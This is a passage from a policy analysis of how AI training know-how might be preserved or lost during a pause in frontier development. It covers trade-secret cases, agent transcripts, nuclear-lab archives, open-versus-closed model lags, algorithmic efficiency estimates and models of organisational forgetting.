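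The files described the hardware and software used to train models, including internal specifications for Google's own AI chips and design documents for the software that manages them. Most of this falls under chip layout on the rebuilding team's checklist. The indictment's general description doesn't mention training data, optimizer settings or post-training, but Google may well document those too. Google restricted sensitive files to employees whose work required them, so Ding's collection mainly reflects what his job allowed him to open.

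At the trial, the two sides disagreed about what such documents are worth on their own. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors counted over 14,000 transferred files and that the trade secret dispute concerned 105 documents. Ding's lawyer said Google had already disclosed much of the technology in patents, and that one item marked confidential was a cartoon. She compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. Prosecutors replied that Google had taken more than a decade to develop the technology.

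Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. A document from his Chinese start-up mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He was therefore offering investors his experience along with the files. Even if the start-up had succeeded, its success would not show how useful the files alone would be to the 2037 team.

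In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing. To convict him of theft, the jury had to find that the documents had economic value because they were secret, but not that a competitor could rebuild Google's system from them.

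The penalties don't settle the question either. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was only zero to six months, which suggests that the court counted very little financial loss, since federal guidelines for theft raise the range as the loss grows. The Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced to 18 Months in Jail* reports that Anthony Levandowski accepted a loss estimate of up to $1.5 million in an earlier case about a single stolen Google document. Such figures depend on what lawyers can prove or negotiate, and they are a poor measure of how much work a document would save a rebuilding team.

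### What xAI says its engineers took

The AI company xAI claims to have lost a broader set of records. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and said he had admitted in writing to stealing secrets. Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and worked on components across all of xAI's technology, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*.

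xAI then sued OpenAI, which had hired him. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, lists the alleged secrets. They include the full source code and architecture of xAI's Grok model, its training and fine-tuning processes, the design of its clusters, and its methods for cabling, power and cooling. If xAI's account is right, Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal accounts, and the files at issue would cover perhaps half of the rebuilding team's checklist. The list doesn't mention datasets or failed experiments. That may only mean that xAI's lawyers expected other items to be easier to defend in court.

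In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for the second time and didn't allow xAI to amend its complaint again. She held that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that, because of the dismissal, the court never considered how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. A trial on that point might have shown whether an experienced rival gains much from another laboratory's files.

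The two cases suggest that as an AI company grows, one employee's files cover less of its know-how. An early xAI engineer reportedly had access to everything, while Google gave Ding access to one area. The British scientists at wartime Los Alamos likewise had access to only part of the project. In a large company, someone with authority over all the departments would have to assemble the archive.

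Former staff couldn't easily replace a missing archive, because both companies required departing employees to return or delete confidential files. If a laboratory closed during a pause and erased its servers, law-abiding engineers would have only their memories, unless an agreement had required the company to keep its records.

### When agents do the writing

Anthropic says that its AI model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure counts code, so it doesn't show who decided what to build. Work by AI agents leaves an unusual amount of text behind. An engineer who repairs a stalled training run herself may leave only a one-line change in the repository. If she gives the job to an agent, she has to describe the problem, and the transcript can preserve every command, result and failed attempt.

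Her corrections may be even more valuable. If the agent restarts the run from the latest checkpoint, for example, she might tell it to use an earlier one because checkpoints saved during a network fault load normally but contain damaged numbers. She may never have written this down before, since all her colleagues knew it. The agent's mistake shows her what an outsider doesn't know, and her correction records in writing what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

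The main objection is the volume of text. If 1,000 engineers each ran 20 agent sessions a day, and each session produced 30,000 words, the laboratory would accumulate 600 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words a day, so the company would need 5,000 full-time readers to keep up. Storage would be easy, since a year of these transcripts would take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk.

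Search software is of limited help because important sessions are rare. Over 250 working days, the laboratory would produce 5 million sessions. Suppose one in 10,000, or 500 in total, explains an important training fault. A search tool that finds 99 percent of these and wrongly selects 1 percent of the rest would return 495 useful sessions and about 50,000 useless ones. A second, more careful search could remove some of the useless ones, but someone would still need to know what to look for.

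The transcripts can also mislead. The agents in *Open-Endedness Bench* often built on improvements that weren't real, and a transcript from such a project would contain many false lessons, confidently stated. Instructions may also be incomplete. "Fix the stalled run" is enough for a model that can already do it, but not for an engineer in 2037 who has no such model. Part of the know-how would then be in the model's parameters, outside the written floor.

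Staff who delegate most of the work may also learn less. AI engineers who have never traced a fault by hand could trust their tools too much, as young weapons designers did during the 1958 test moratorium. Little public evidence shows whether this is happening at frontier laboratories.

Even if staff are learning less, the amount of know-how preserved in writing could still rise. The 2037 team would benefit from better transcripts however little the former staff had learned. An authorised restart by the original employees would suffer more, because they would return with less skill. In both cases, a short note after each important session, giving the conclusion and how sure the engineer was of it, would probably be more useful than the full transcript.

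### How Los Alamos preserves its knowledge

Los Alamos has already had to deal with too many documents and too few people who remember what they mean. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports in the spring 2026 issue of its magazine, *National Security Science*, that more than half of its staff have worked there for less than five years. Its National Security Research Center, founded in 2019, holds tens of millions of items. The laboratory calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index its documents.

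It therefore uses language models to summarise and index them. A chatbot called Terrier searches more than two million classified documents and answers questions with results from them. To build its first index, staff interviewed weapons experts and mapped how their concepts were related. Old scanning software misread many documents, which led to poor indexing, so the team had to rescan them with better tools.

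Without an index, people can overlook records for decades. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) mentions a rediscovered manual for assembling the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. It also describes researchers who studied the first nuclear test more than 75 years later, using historical documents they had not seen before.

The best example of useful old records comes from the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which made thousands of plutonium cores before it closed. Its staff documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos says the documents still improve its decisions. The contrast with Fogbank suggests that a closed factory can leave good instructions if workers write them while production continues. The Rocky Flats example doesn't prove that instructions alone would be enough, because Los Alamos also has experienced staff.

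Full-scale nuclear testing left a poorer record. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, recalls that scientists were too busy to preserve their knowledge, which passed "from one brain to another". Some of it disappeared after testing stopped. Frontier AI developers are also in a hurry, and a pause might give them little warning.

Los Alamos now records experts on video, often shortly before they retire, and has made more than 100 recordings in eight years. At that pace, an AI laboratory with 500 people worth interviewing would need about forty years. The designers of the W93, a new warhead, document their decisions and the processes behind them as they go. The programme has also collected the essential material for new employees, and its organisers estimate that this saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching.

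That is a small part of what a newcomer needs. Los Alamos also runs a three-year course for 10 to 15 weapons specialists at a time, who study for up to 20 hours a week, or up to about 2,900 hours in total at 48 weeks a year. One of its physicists says people in weapons design take five to ten years to become truly productive. At the laboratory's X-ray facility, recent graduates learn by working beside the operators and firing experiments themselves. Los Alamos therefore relies on its archive to support trained people, whereas the 2037 team would have only the archive.

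These accounts come from the laboratory's own magazine, which has an interest in presenting the programmes as successful. They include no independent test of what a newcomer could do with the archive alone.

Before a pause, an AI developer would probably need to record decisions during its training runs, collect files from every department, and keep the links between code, experiments and conversations working. It should also interview the staff who handled serious faults, well before they leave, preferably using an interviewer who doesn't already know the answers. It could then give the archive to outside engineers and ask them to repeat a small training run. The archivists would learn what was missing from the questions these engineers had to ask the staff, while somebody could still answer them.

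## The distance between the published record and the closed frontier

If the laboratories' internal files stay secret or disappear, the 2037 team will have only what was public when the pause began. It will have to rediscover the secret methods behind the best closed models or do without them. Because outsiders can't see those methods, most estimates of the gap measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

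### How long open models take to catch up

Epoch AI bases its main estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They gave every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where α is a constant for each test and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because the models took overlapping sets of tests, the researchers could fit all the constants together and compare models that had never taken the same test. A single number hides differences in skill, though. Several Claude models did better on a coding test than the formula predicted, and worse on one with images.

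Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of Epoch's re-estimates. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months.

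The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' cyber skills with short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older, and about as well on a simulated attack as one nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in the attack result because it used only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

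Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of updates, adds two results from the autumn.

| Measure | Period or models | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
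| AISI, cyber tasks | Leading open models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three- and four-month figures are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests are also imperfect, because the companies that host open models may run degraded versions of them.

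The gap between open and closed models has also varied widely around its average. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a single independent test, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 then appeared only four months after the first closed reasoning model, although it didn't fully catch up. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

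A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the frontier is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another combined index, matched a closed model 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long before GLM-5.2 a closed model reached 51, and doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60.

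### Why know-how may lag more or less than capability

These figures describe finished models, whose scores depend on more than their developers' know-how. The written record could therefore be further behind the frontier or closer to it than the figures suggest.

One complication is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs several-fold.

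Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Kratsios gave no public proof, and Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and K3 were not enough to train such a model.

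K3's uneven skills offer some indirect evidence. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 76 percent for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters, which block advanced hacking requests, kept such material out of any answers Moonshot copied. But a model could show the same pattern if its developer had focused less on hacking.

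If an open developer used distillation, its model's score partly reflects the closed model's abilities, so the lag understates the gap in know-how. The 2037 team may have no closed model to learn from, but it could still use a closed model's answers if somebody had published them as a dataset, since they are ordinary text. Olmo 3's developers also used some distillation, and because they released their training data, an archive can preserve the results.

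The lag also underestimates the distance because technical reports have gaps. An open developer may match a four-month-old closed model using a data filter that its own report doesn't describe, in which case the written record is more than four months behind. Secret efficiency gains are left out too. If an open and a closed developer release equally good models on the same day, the measured lag is zero, even if the closed developer used a quarter of the computation and its methods are therefore four times as efficient.

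A shortage of chips, by contrast, makes the lag between open and closed models overstate the gap in know-how. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so an open developer may know how to build a better model but be unable to afford it. Epoch also points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, which would account for most of a four-month lag.

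Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of chips and know-how in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 by training computation, release date and developer. At the frontier, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. This suggests that much of the measured lag comes from chips, so the know-how gap may be smaller than the lag implies.

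Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. This gap does not necessarily reflect secrets, because the measure counts any advantage, whether or not the developer published it. Microsoft had the highest figure, and its small Phi models are known for learning from synthetic text, which often comes from a larger model. Efficiency also differed by a factor of 41 between the stronger and weaker models of the same company, so even a company with all its own files evidently gets very uneven results.

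### From months to computing power

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. A method that halves the computation needed for a result therefore counts as much as doubling the number of chips. If methods improve by a factor g each year and the published record trails by L years, the secret methods are

g^L

times as efficient as the published ones. For a four-month lag, L is 1/3.

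| Lag | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 10 | 60 |

Suppose a run would take three months with the secret methods. With a gap of 1.8, the 2037 team would need about five and a half months to get the same result on the same chips. With a gap of 3.9, it would need almost a year, so it could make three attempts in its three years instead of twelve.

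The same gaps look less serious when expressed as test scores. In Mertens and colleagues' data, ten times as much computation raised the natural log of the odds of a correct answer by 0.79 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At that rate, a model that scores 50 percent would score about 55 percent with methods 1.8 times as efficient and about 61 percent with methods 3.9 times as efficient.

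The formula requires the lag in methods alone, but the published estimates also include the effect of differences in computation. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year while the leaders' training runs grow fourfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, so a four-month lag in capability corresponds to a gap in effective compute of 24^(1/3), or about 2.9 times. If the closed developer used 2.9 times as much computation as the open one, that difference explains the entire gap, and the two developers' methods are equally good.

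The formula g^L also simplifies by giving the same ratio for models of every size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A secret whose advantage grows with scale like this would be worth far more to a frontier team than small trials suggest. Some gaps in know-how may have no equivalent in chips, because a team that doesn't know how to keep a large run stable can't always solve the problem by making the run longer.

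### The dispute over g

Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. This range matters for any pause that relies on limits on computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering such limits as methods improved, and that the approach would fail if a single consumer chip became enough to train a dangerous model.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), one of the early estimates, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.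 Their data ended in 2023 and covered only initial training, so the estimate leaves out the later gains from post-training.

Ho and different colleagues later got a figure of 6 from the scores behind the Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave 10 and 20.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training computation that had reached each of several capability levels. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gave almost 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold reduction in the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

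A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that claim but still distrusted the method because its results ranged from 2× to 30,000×, depending on the capability level. The two then compared forecasts for the next year and roughly agreed on a 13-fold fall in the computation needed to reach one test score. The critic added that such a forecast would probably overstate real progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests.

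Comparing individual models can give absurd rates. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it calls speculative, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi appeared less than six months later and scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's 150. If better methods alone explained why Kimi needed an eleventh of the computation, the rate g would be about 170. Distillation, a wrong estimate for GPT-5 or an inefficient GPT-5 run seems more likely to explain much of the difference.

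Much of the disagreement concerns what g should measure. MIRI's post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly an existing capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Once a strong model exists, other developers know what is possible and can copy its answers. Progress at the frontier may be slower because there is no stronger model to copy.

For the written record, g should include better data and post-training but not help from a stronger model. MIRI's figures are therefore probably too high here, and the 2024 figure too low. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. That excludes each developer's own advantages. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10 for all training, with a range from 2 to 50. A value between 6 and 10 seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't rule out 3 or 20.

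The source of the progress also affects how much of it an archive can hold. In the experiment with the Transformer, most of the gain over the older design came from two public changes, the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training text. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the recent progress, and data is among the things developers document worst. The 2037 team might therefore have nearly all the important architectural ideas but lack the datasets that made the last models so efficient.

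### Unreleased models

All the estimates of lag leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger because leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, whether for safety or business reasons. Its list of models includes Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician of May 2026, marked as unreleased and with no index score.

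Even a released model doesn't reflect its developer's current methods, because the engineers settled most of the recipe before a training run that may have lasted months, and they have learned more since. If a closed developer's current methods are three months ahead of those in its newest public model, a four-month lag becomes seven months. At g = 10, the gap rises from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 3.8.

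Some companies that used to publish their weights have also begun to keep them private. Meta was a leading advocate of open models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Meta has said it plans to release open versions of its new models eventually. If a pause began before then, the public would have neither the weights nor a detailed recipe.

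Withholding a model also makes distillation harder, so open models might fall further behind closed ones even if the written record gets no worse. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI says its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open developers will repeat those jumps.

With g between 6 and 10 and a total lag of four to twelve months, the secret methods would be roughly two to ten times as efficient as the public ones when a pause began. The upper end allows for unreleased models and incomplete reports. If chips explain most of the measured lag, the true ratio could be below two.

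### What happens when the frontier stops

Once a pause began, open developers who were four months behind would no longer be four months from catching up, because they couldn't do the necessary training runs either. The gap between secret and public methods could change only if people published, leaked or discovered something.

Publication could close most of the gap quickly, but companies that expected to compete again after the pause would have a reason to keep their methods secret. A ban on publishing training methods would keep the gap as it is, apart from leaks. Know-how already spreads when researchers change jobs, gossip, or reconstruct a rival's work from public information. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.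 A pause that put many engineers out of work might spread know-how faster at first, but what they told new colleagues would reach the 2037 team only if somebody wrote it down.

Permitted research could also narrow the gap. If public methods improve by a factor r each year and the secret ones stay the same, a gap of size G closes in

ln G / ln r

years. Suppose public research continues slowly, with r = 1.5. A gap of 1.8 would close in about a year and a half, a gap of 3.9 in a little over three years, and a tenfold gap in less than six. If the closed developers also did permitted research and kept their results private, the gap could widen instead.

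These times may be too short, because researchers could test their ideas only on small models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Better chips could make up for a gap in methods even if nobody discovered the secrets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 1.3-fold yearly increase in the computing power that a given sum buys. If that continued for ten years, the same budget would buy about 14 times as much computation in 2037, more than offsetting a tenfold gap. If the agreement also halted chip development, the team would need more chips or longer runs instead.

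## How written records limit loss over a long pause

The gap between secret and public methods already exists on the day a pause begins. More losses follow as people forget or leave and files vanish or stop working. A simple model combines them:

W(t) = E × (1 − d·u(t)) × (1 − p(t)).

W(t) is the effort, in team-months, to rebuild the capability after a pause of t years. E is the effort to regain it with no documents and no experienced people. The other symbols are shares between 0 and 1: d is the share of the know-how that developers documented, u(t) is the share of that record still usable after t years, and p(t) is the share of practitioners' skill that the team can still draw on. Each share is weighted by effort, so a detail that would take ten team-months to rediscover counts ten times as much as one that would take one.

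The first bracket is the share of know-how missing from the usable record, and the second is the share missing from people's memories. Multiplying them assumes that the team has to rediscover only what is missing from both. If the record covers 60 percent and people remember half of everything, they remember half of the 40 percent the record lacks, and the team has to rediscover the other 20 percent.

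### The limit that a maintained record sets

If somebody keeps the whole record usable, u stays at 1 and the effort is E(1 − d)(1 − p). The last factor can't exceed 1, so

W(t) ≤ E(1 − d)

however long the pause lasts. Even when every practitioner has gone, the team has to rediscover only what nobody wrote down. This is the claim of a high written floor in symbols, since a lower limit on capability is also an upper limit on rebuild effort. It holds only while u stays at 1. For a decaying record the limit is E(1 − d·u(t)), which slowly rises to E.

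Suppose, for illustration, that E is 100 team-months and d is 0.7. Suppose also that practitioners' skill falls as p = e^(−0.2t), or about 18 percent a year, and the usable record as u = e^(−0.05t), or about 5 percent a year. These numbers are not based on measurements.

| Length of pause | Effort with a decaying record | With a maintained record | With no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29 | 19 | 63 |
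| 10 years | 50 | 26 | 86 |
| 15 years | 64 | 29 | 95 |
| 30 years | 84 | 30 | 100 |

A neglected archive saves the most work, 37 team-months, about eight years into a pause. After that, it loses more value to decay than it gains from the loss of people. A maintained archive keeps gaining value and saves 70 team-months after thirty years.

The 2037 team can't reach any practitioners, so its p is zero. It needs 58 team-months with a decaying record and 30 with a maintained one. If its sixty engineers count as one team, they have 36 team-months over their three years, which is enough to finish six months early with the maintained record but too little with the decaying one.

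The multiplication also assumes that people are no more likely to remember what is in the record than what isn't. In practice, they probably write down and remember the same main ideas, and lose the same small details. If the decaying record contained everything that people still remembered, the effort after five years would be 45 team-months instead of 29. If people remembered only things that the record lacked, it would be 9. After fifteen years the range is only 62 to 67, because so few people are left that what they remember makes little difference. The limit for a maintained record holds either way, since the record still covers the share d.

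### How fast organisations forget

The example's rate for u is a guess, but for p there is research on organisational forgetting, the loss of a firm's production experience over time. Most of this research starts from the learning curve, L = A·X^θ, where L is the labour needed for one more unit, X is the firm's experience, A is a constant and θ is a negative number. Older studies set X equal to the number of units the firm had ever built, so experience could only grow.

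Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in 1990 in a study of Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. They let experience fade each month:

X_t = δX_(t−1) + q_(t−1),

where δ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next and q is the month's output. A yard that had been busy recently would then be more efficient than one that had built the same number of ships earlier. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes César Hidalgo's summary of the research, gives their result as a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month. At that pace only 3 to 14 percent of a yard's experience would be left after a year.

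Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new dataset from original records in the National Archives that let him account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard's switch to a harder design can look like forgetting. He found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". According to the same blog post, his estimate was 3 to 6 percent a month, and a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right only at the upper end of the range, since a yard losing 3 percent a month would lose about 31 percent in a year.

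In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, using Lockheed's figures for the direct labour hours spent on each plane. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from four to 42 a year. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first, but the hours then began to rise, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain.

Benkard could account for both the fall and the rise by including forgetting in the model. His preferred estimate of δ is 0.96 per month, so 61 percent of the firm's experience would survive a year without production. With his value of −0.63 for θ, that loss would raise the hours per plane by a little over a third.

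| Estimate | Monthly loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Effort after 5 years, decaying record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | Almost none | 45 |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 3–6%, possibly zero | 48–69% | 2–16% | 38–44 |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 9% | 42 |
| Illustrative example | 1.7% | 82% | 37% | 29 |

The last column shows the illustrative model's result for each rate. After five years, rates of 3 percent and 25 percent a month give almost the same rebuild effort, because nearly all the skill is gone in both cases. The difference would matter to a factory manager planning next year's output, but only a rate close to zero would change the five-year result much.

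Some researchers do think the rate is that low. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner for its manufacturer. They found that costs rose slightly after strikes at both companies but soon returned to normal, perhaps because supervisors and managers had taken over the regular workers' jobs on the line. Their model of MD-80 costs included strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes, but no forgetting by the organisation, and it closely matched the actual costs.

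They had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011 and used a substitute measure, so their argument against Benkard is weaker than their argument about the plane in their own study. Benkard had also considered and rejected a strike as the cause of Lockheed's rising hours. Still, the studies together make 4 percent a month look more like a high estimate than a typical one.

David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* found that staff turnover at ambulance companies contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills. If the same split applied to the example's 18 percent annual loss, a government that paid every practitioner to stay available would face only the loss from skill decay. If it let the written record decay, rebuilding would take 13 team-months after a five-year pause and 42 after fifteen years. If it instead maintained the record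 and let people leave, rebuilding would take 19 and 29 team-months. Under these assumptions, paying people is better for pauses shorter than about nine years, and maintaining the record is better for longer ones.

### Why factory rates may not fit AI research

Aircraft workers learn mainly by repeating a task until they do it quickly. In semiconductor and chemical plants, Benkard notes, learning comes more from engineers who keep adjusting the process. Frontier training is more like this engineering work. Many of its lessons end up as settings or code, so they don't leave with the person who learned them. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented organisational forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all labour-intensive industries with high turnover.

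Lockheed's union contract, which has no equivalent at AI companies, also made forgetting worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm. The firm might be a closer comparison because its staff, like AI researchers, worked on projects and presumably left plans and calculations behind. But it kept taking on projects, so its staff kept practising.

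That limitation applies to nearly all of this research. Lockheed still built four planes in its slowest year. The laboratory experiment in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* found that people forgot more when they had learned more or been away longer, but its longest break was 114 days. We can't tell from a curve fitted to slow months what ten years of complete inactivity would do. Fogbank is a better guide, and almost everyone with expertise in it had left within about eleven years. At the example's rate, 11 percent of the skill would remain after the same time, which may be too optimistic for a closed operation.

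A pause that permits small training runs falls somewhere in between. Benkard measured how much experience carried over between similar products at Lockheed, which built a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants as the original. Experience with one version counted only about 70 percent towards the other, and the first plane of the new type took roughly 25 percent more labour than a standard one would have. Benkard regards 70 percent as an upper limit for what carries over between entirely different aircraft. A small model and a frontier model probably have less in common than two versions of one plane, at least in the parts of the work that involve thousands of chips.

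Factory studies also measure how much production slows when experience is lost. Lockheed, for example, took longer to build its planes after losing experience, but it could still build them. A team rebuilding frontier AI training after a long pause may fail altogether.

### When reading the record takes skill

Lockheed's workers slowed down even though the company presumably still had its drawings. Either the drawings omitted much of what made the workers fast, or workers couldn't learn it from a drawing. The model can represent omissions with a lower d, but it can't represent the second possibility because it treats text and people as substitutes, so either can replace the other. If they are complements, each depends on the other, and a document loses value when the last person who understands it retires.

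To allow for this, replace u(t) with u(t) × r(t), where

r(t) = k + (1 − k)p(t).

Here k is the share of the usable record that a competent outsider can apply without a practitioner's help. At k = 1, text and people are substitutes, as before. At k = 0, nobody can use the record without practitioners, so r falls exactly as fast as their skill does. The other numbers in this table come from the illustrative example.

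| k | 5 years, decaying record | 5 years, maintained | 15 years, decaying record | 15 years, maintained | Limit with a maintained record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 19 | 64 | 29 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 25 | 70 | 41 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 33 | 79 | 60 | 65 |
| 0 | 51 | 47 | 93 | 92 | 100 |

The limit on rebuild effort is now E(1 − dk), which rises as k falls, even if every file is in perfect condition. At k = 0.5, rebuilding with a maintained record after fifteen years takes 60 team-months, about twice as much as before. At k = 0, the record saves only 3 team-months compared with no record. Its value peaks after three and a half years, when half the skill is left, and then declines as fewer people can read it.

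The evidence on k is mixed. The Livermore physicists had never worked on weapons but got a long way with public literature, while good experimenters struggled to build cyclotrons from Berkeley's papers. The ByteDance group's partial success with DeepSeek's paper is weak evidence about k, because its members were active experts. k surely also depends on the document. Anyone who can start the program can use a settings file, but a logbook entry about a worrying error curve mostly helps somebody who has watched many such curves. If the entries that are hardest to understand also describe the faults that take the most work to rediscover, k will be lower than an estimate based on the number of readable pages.

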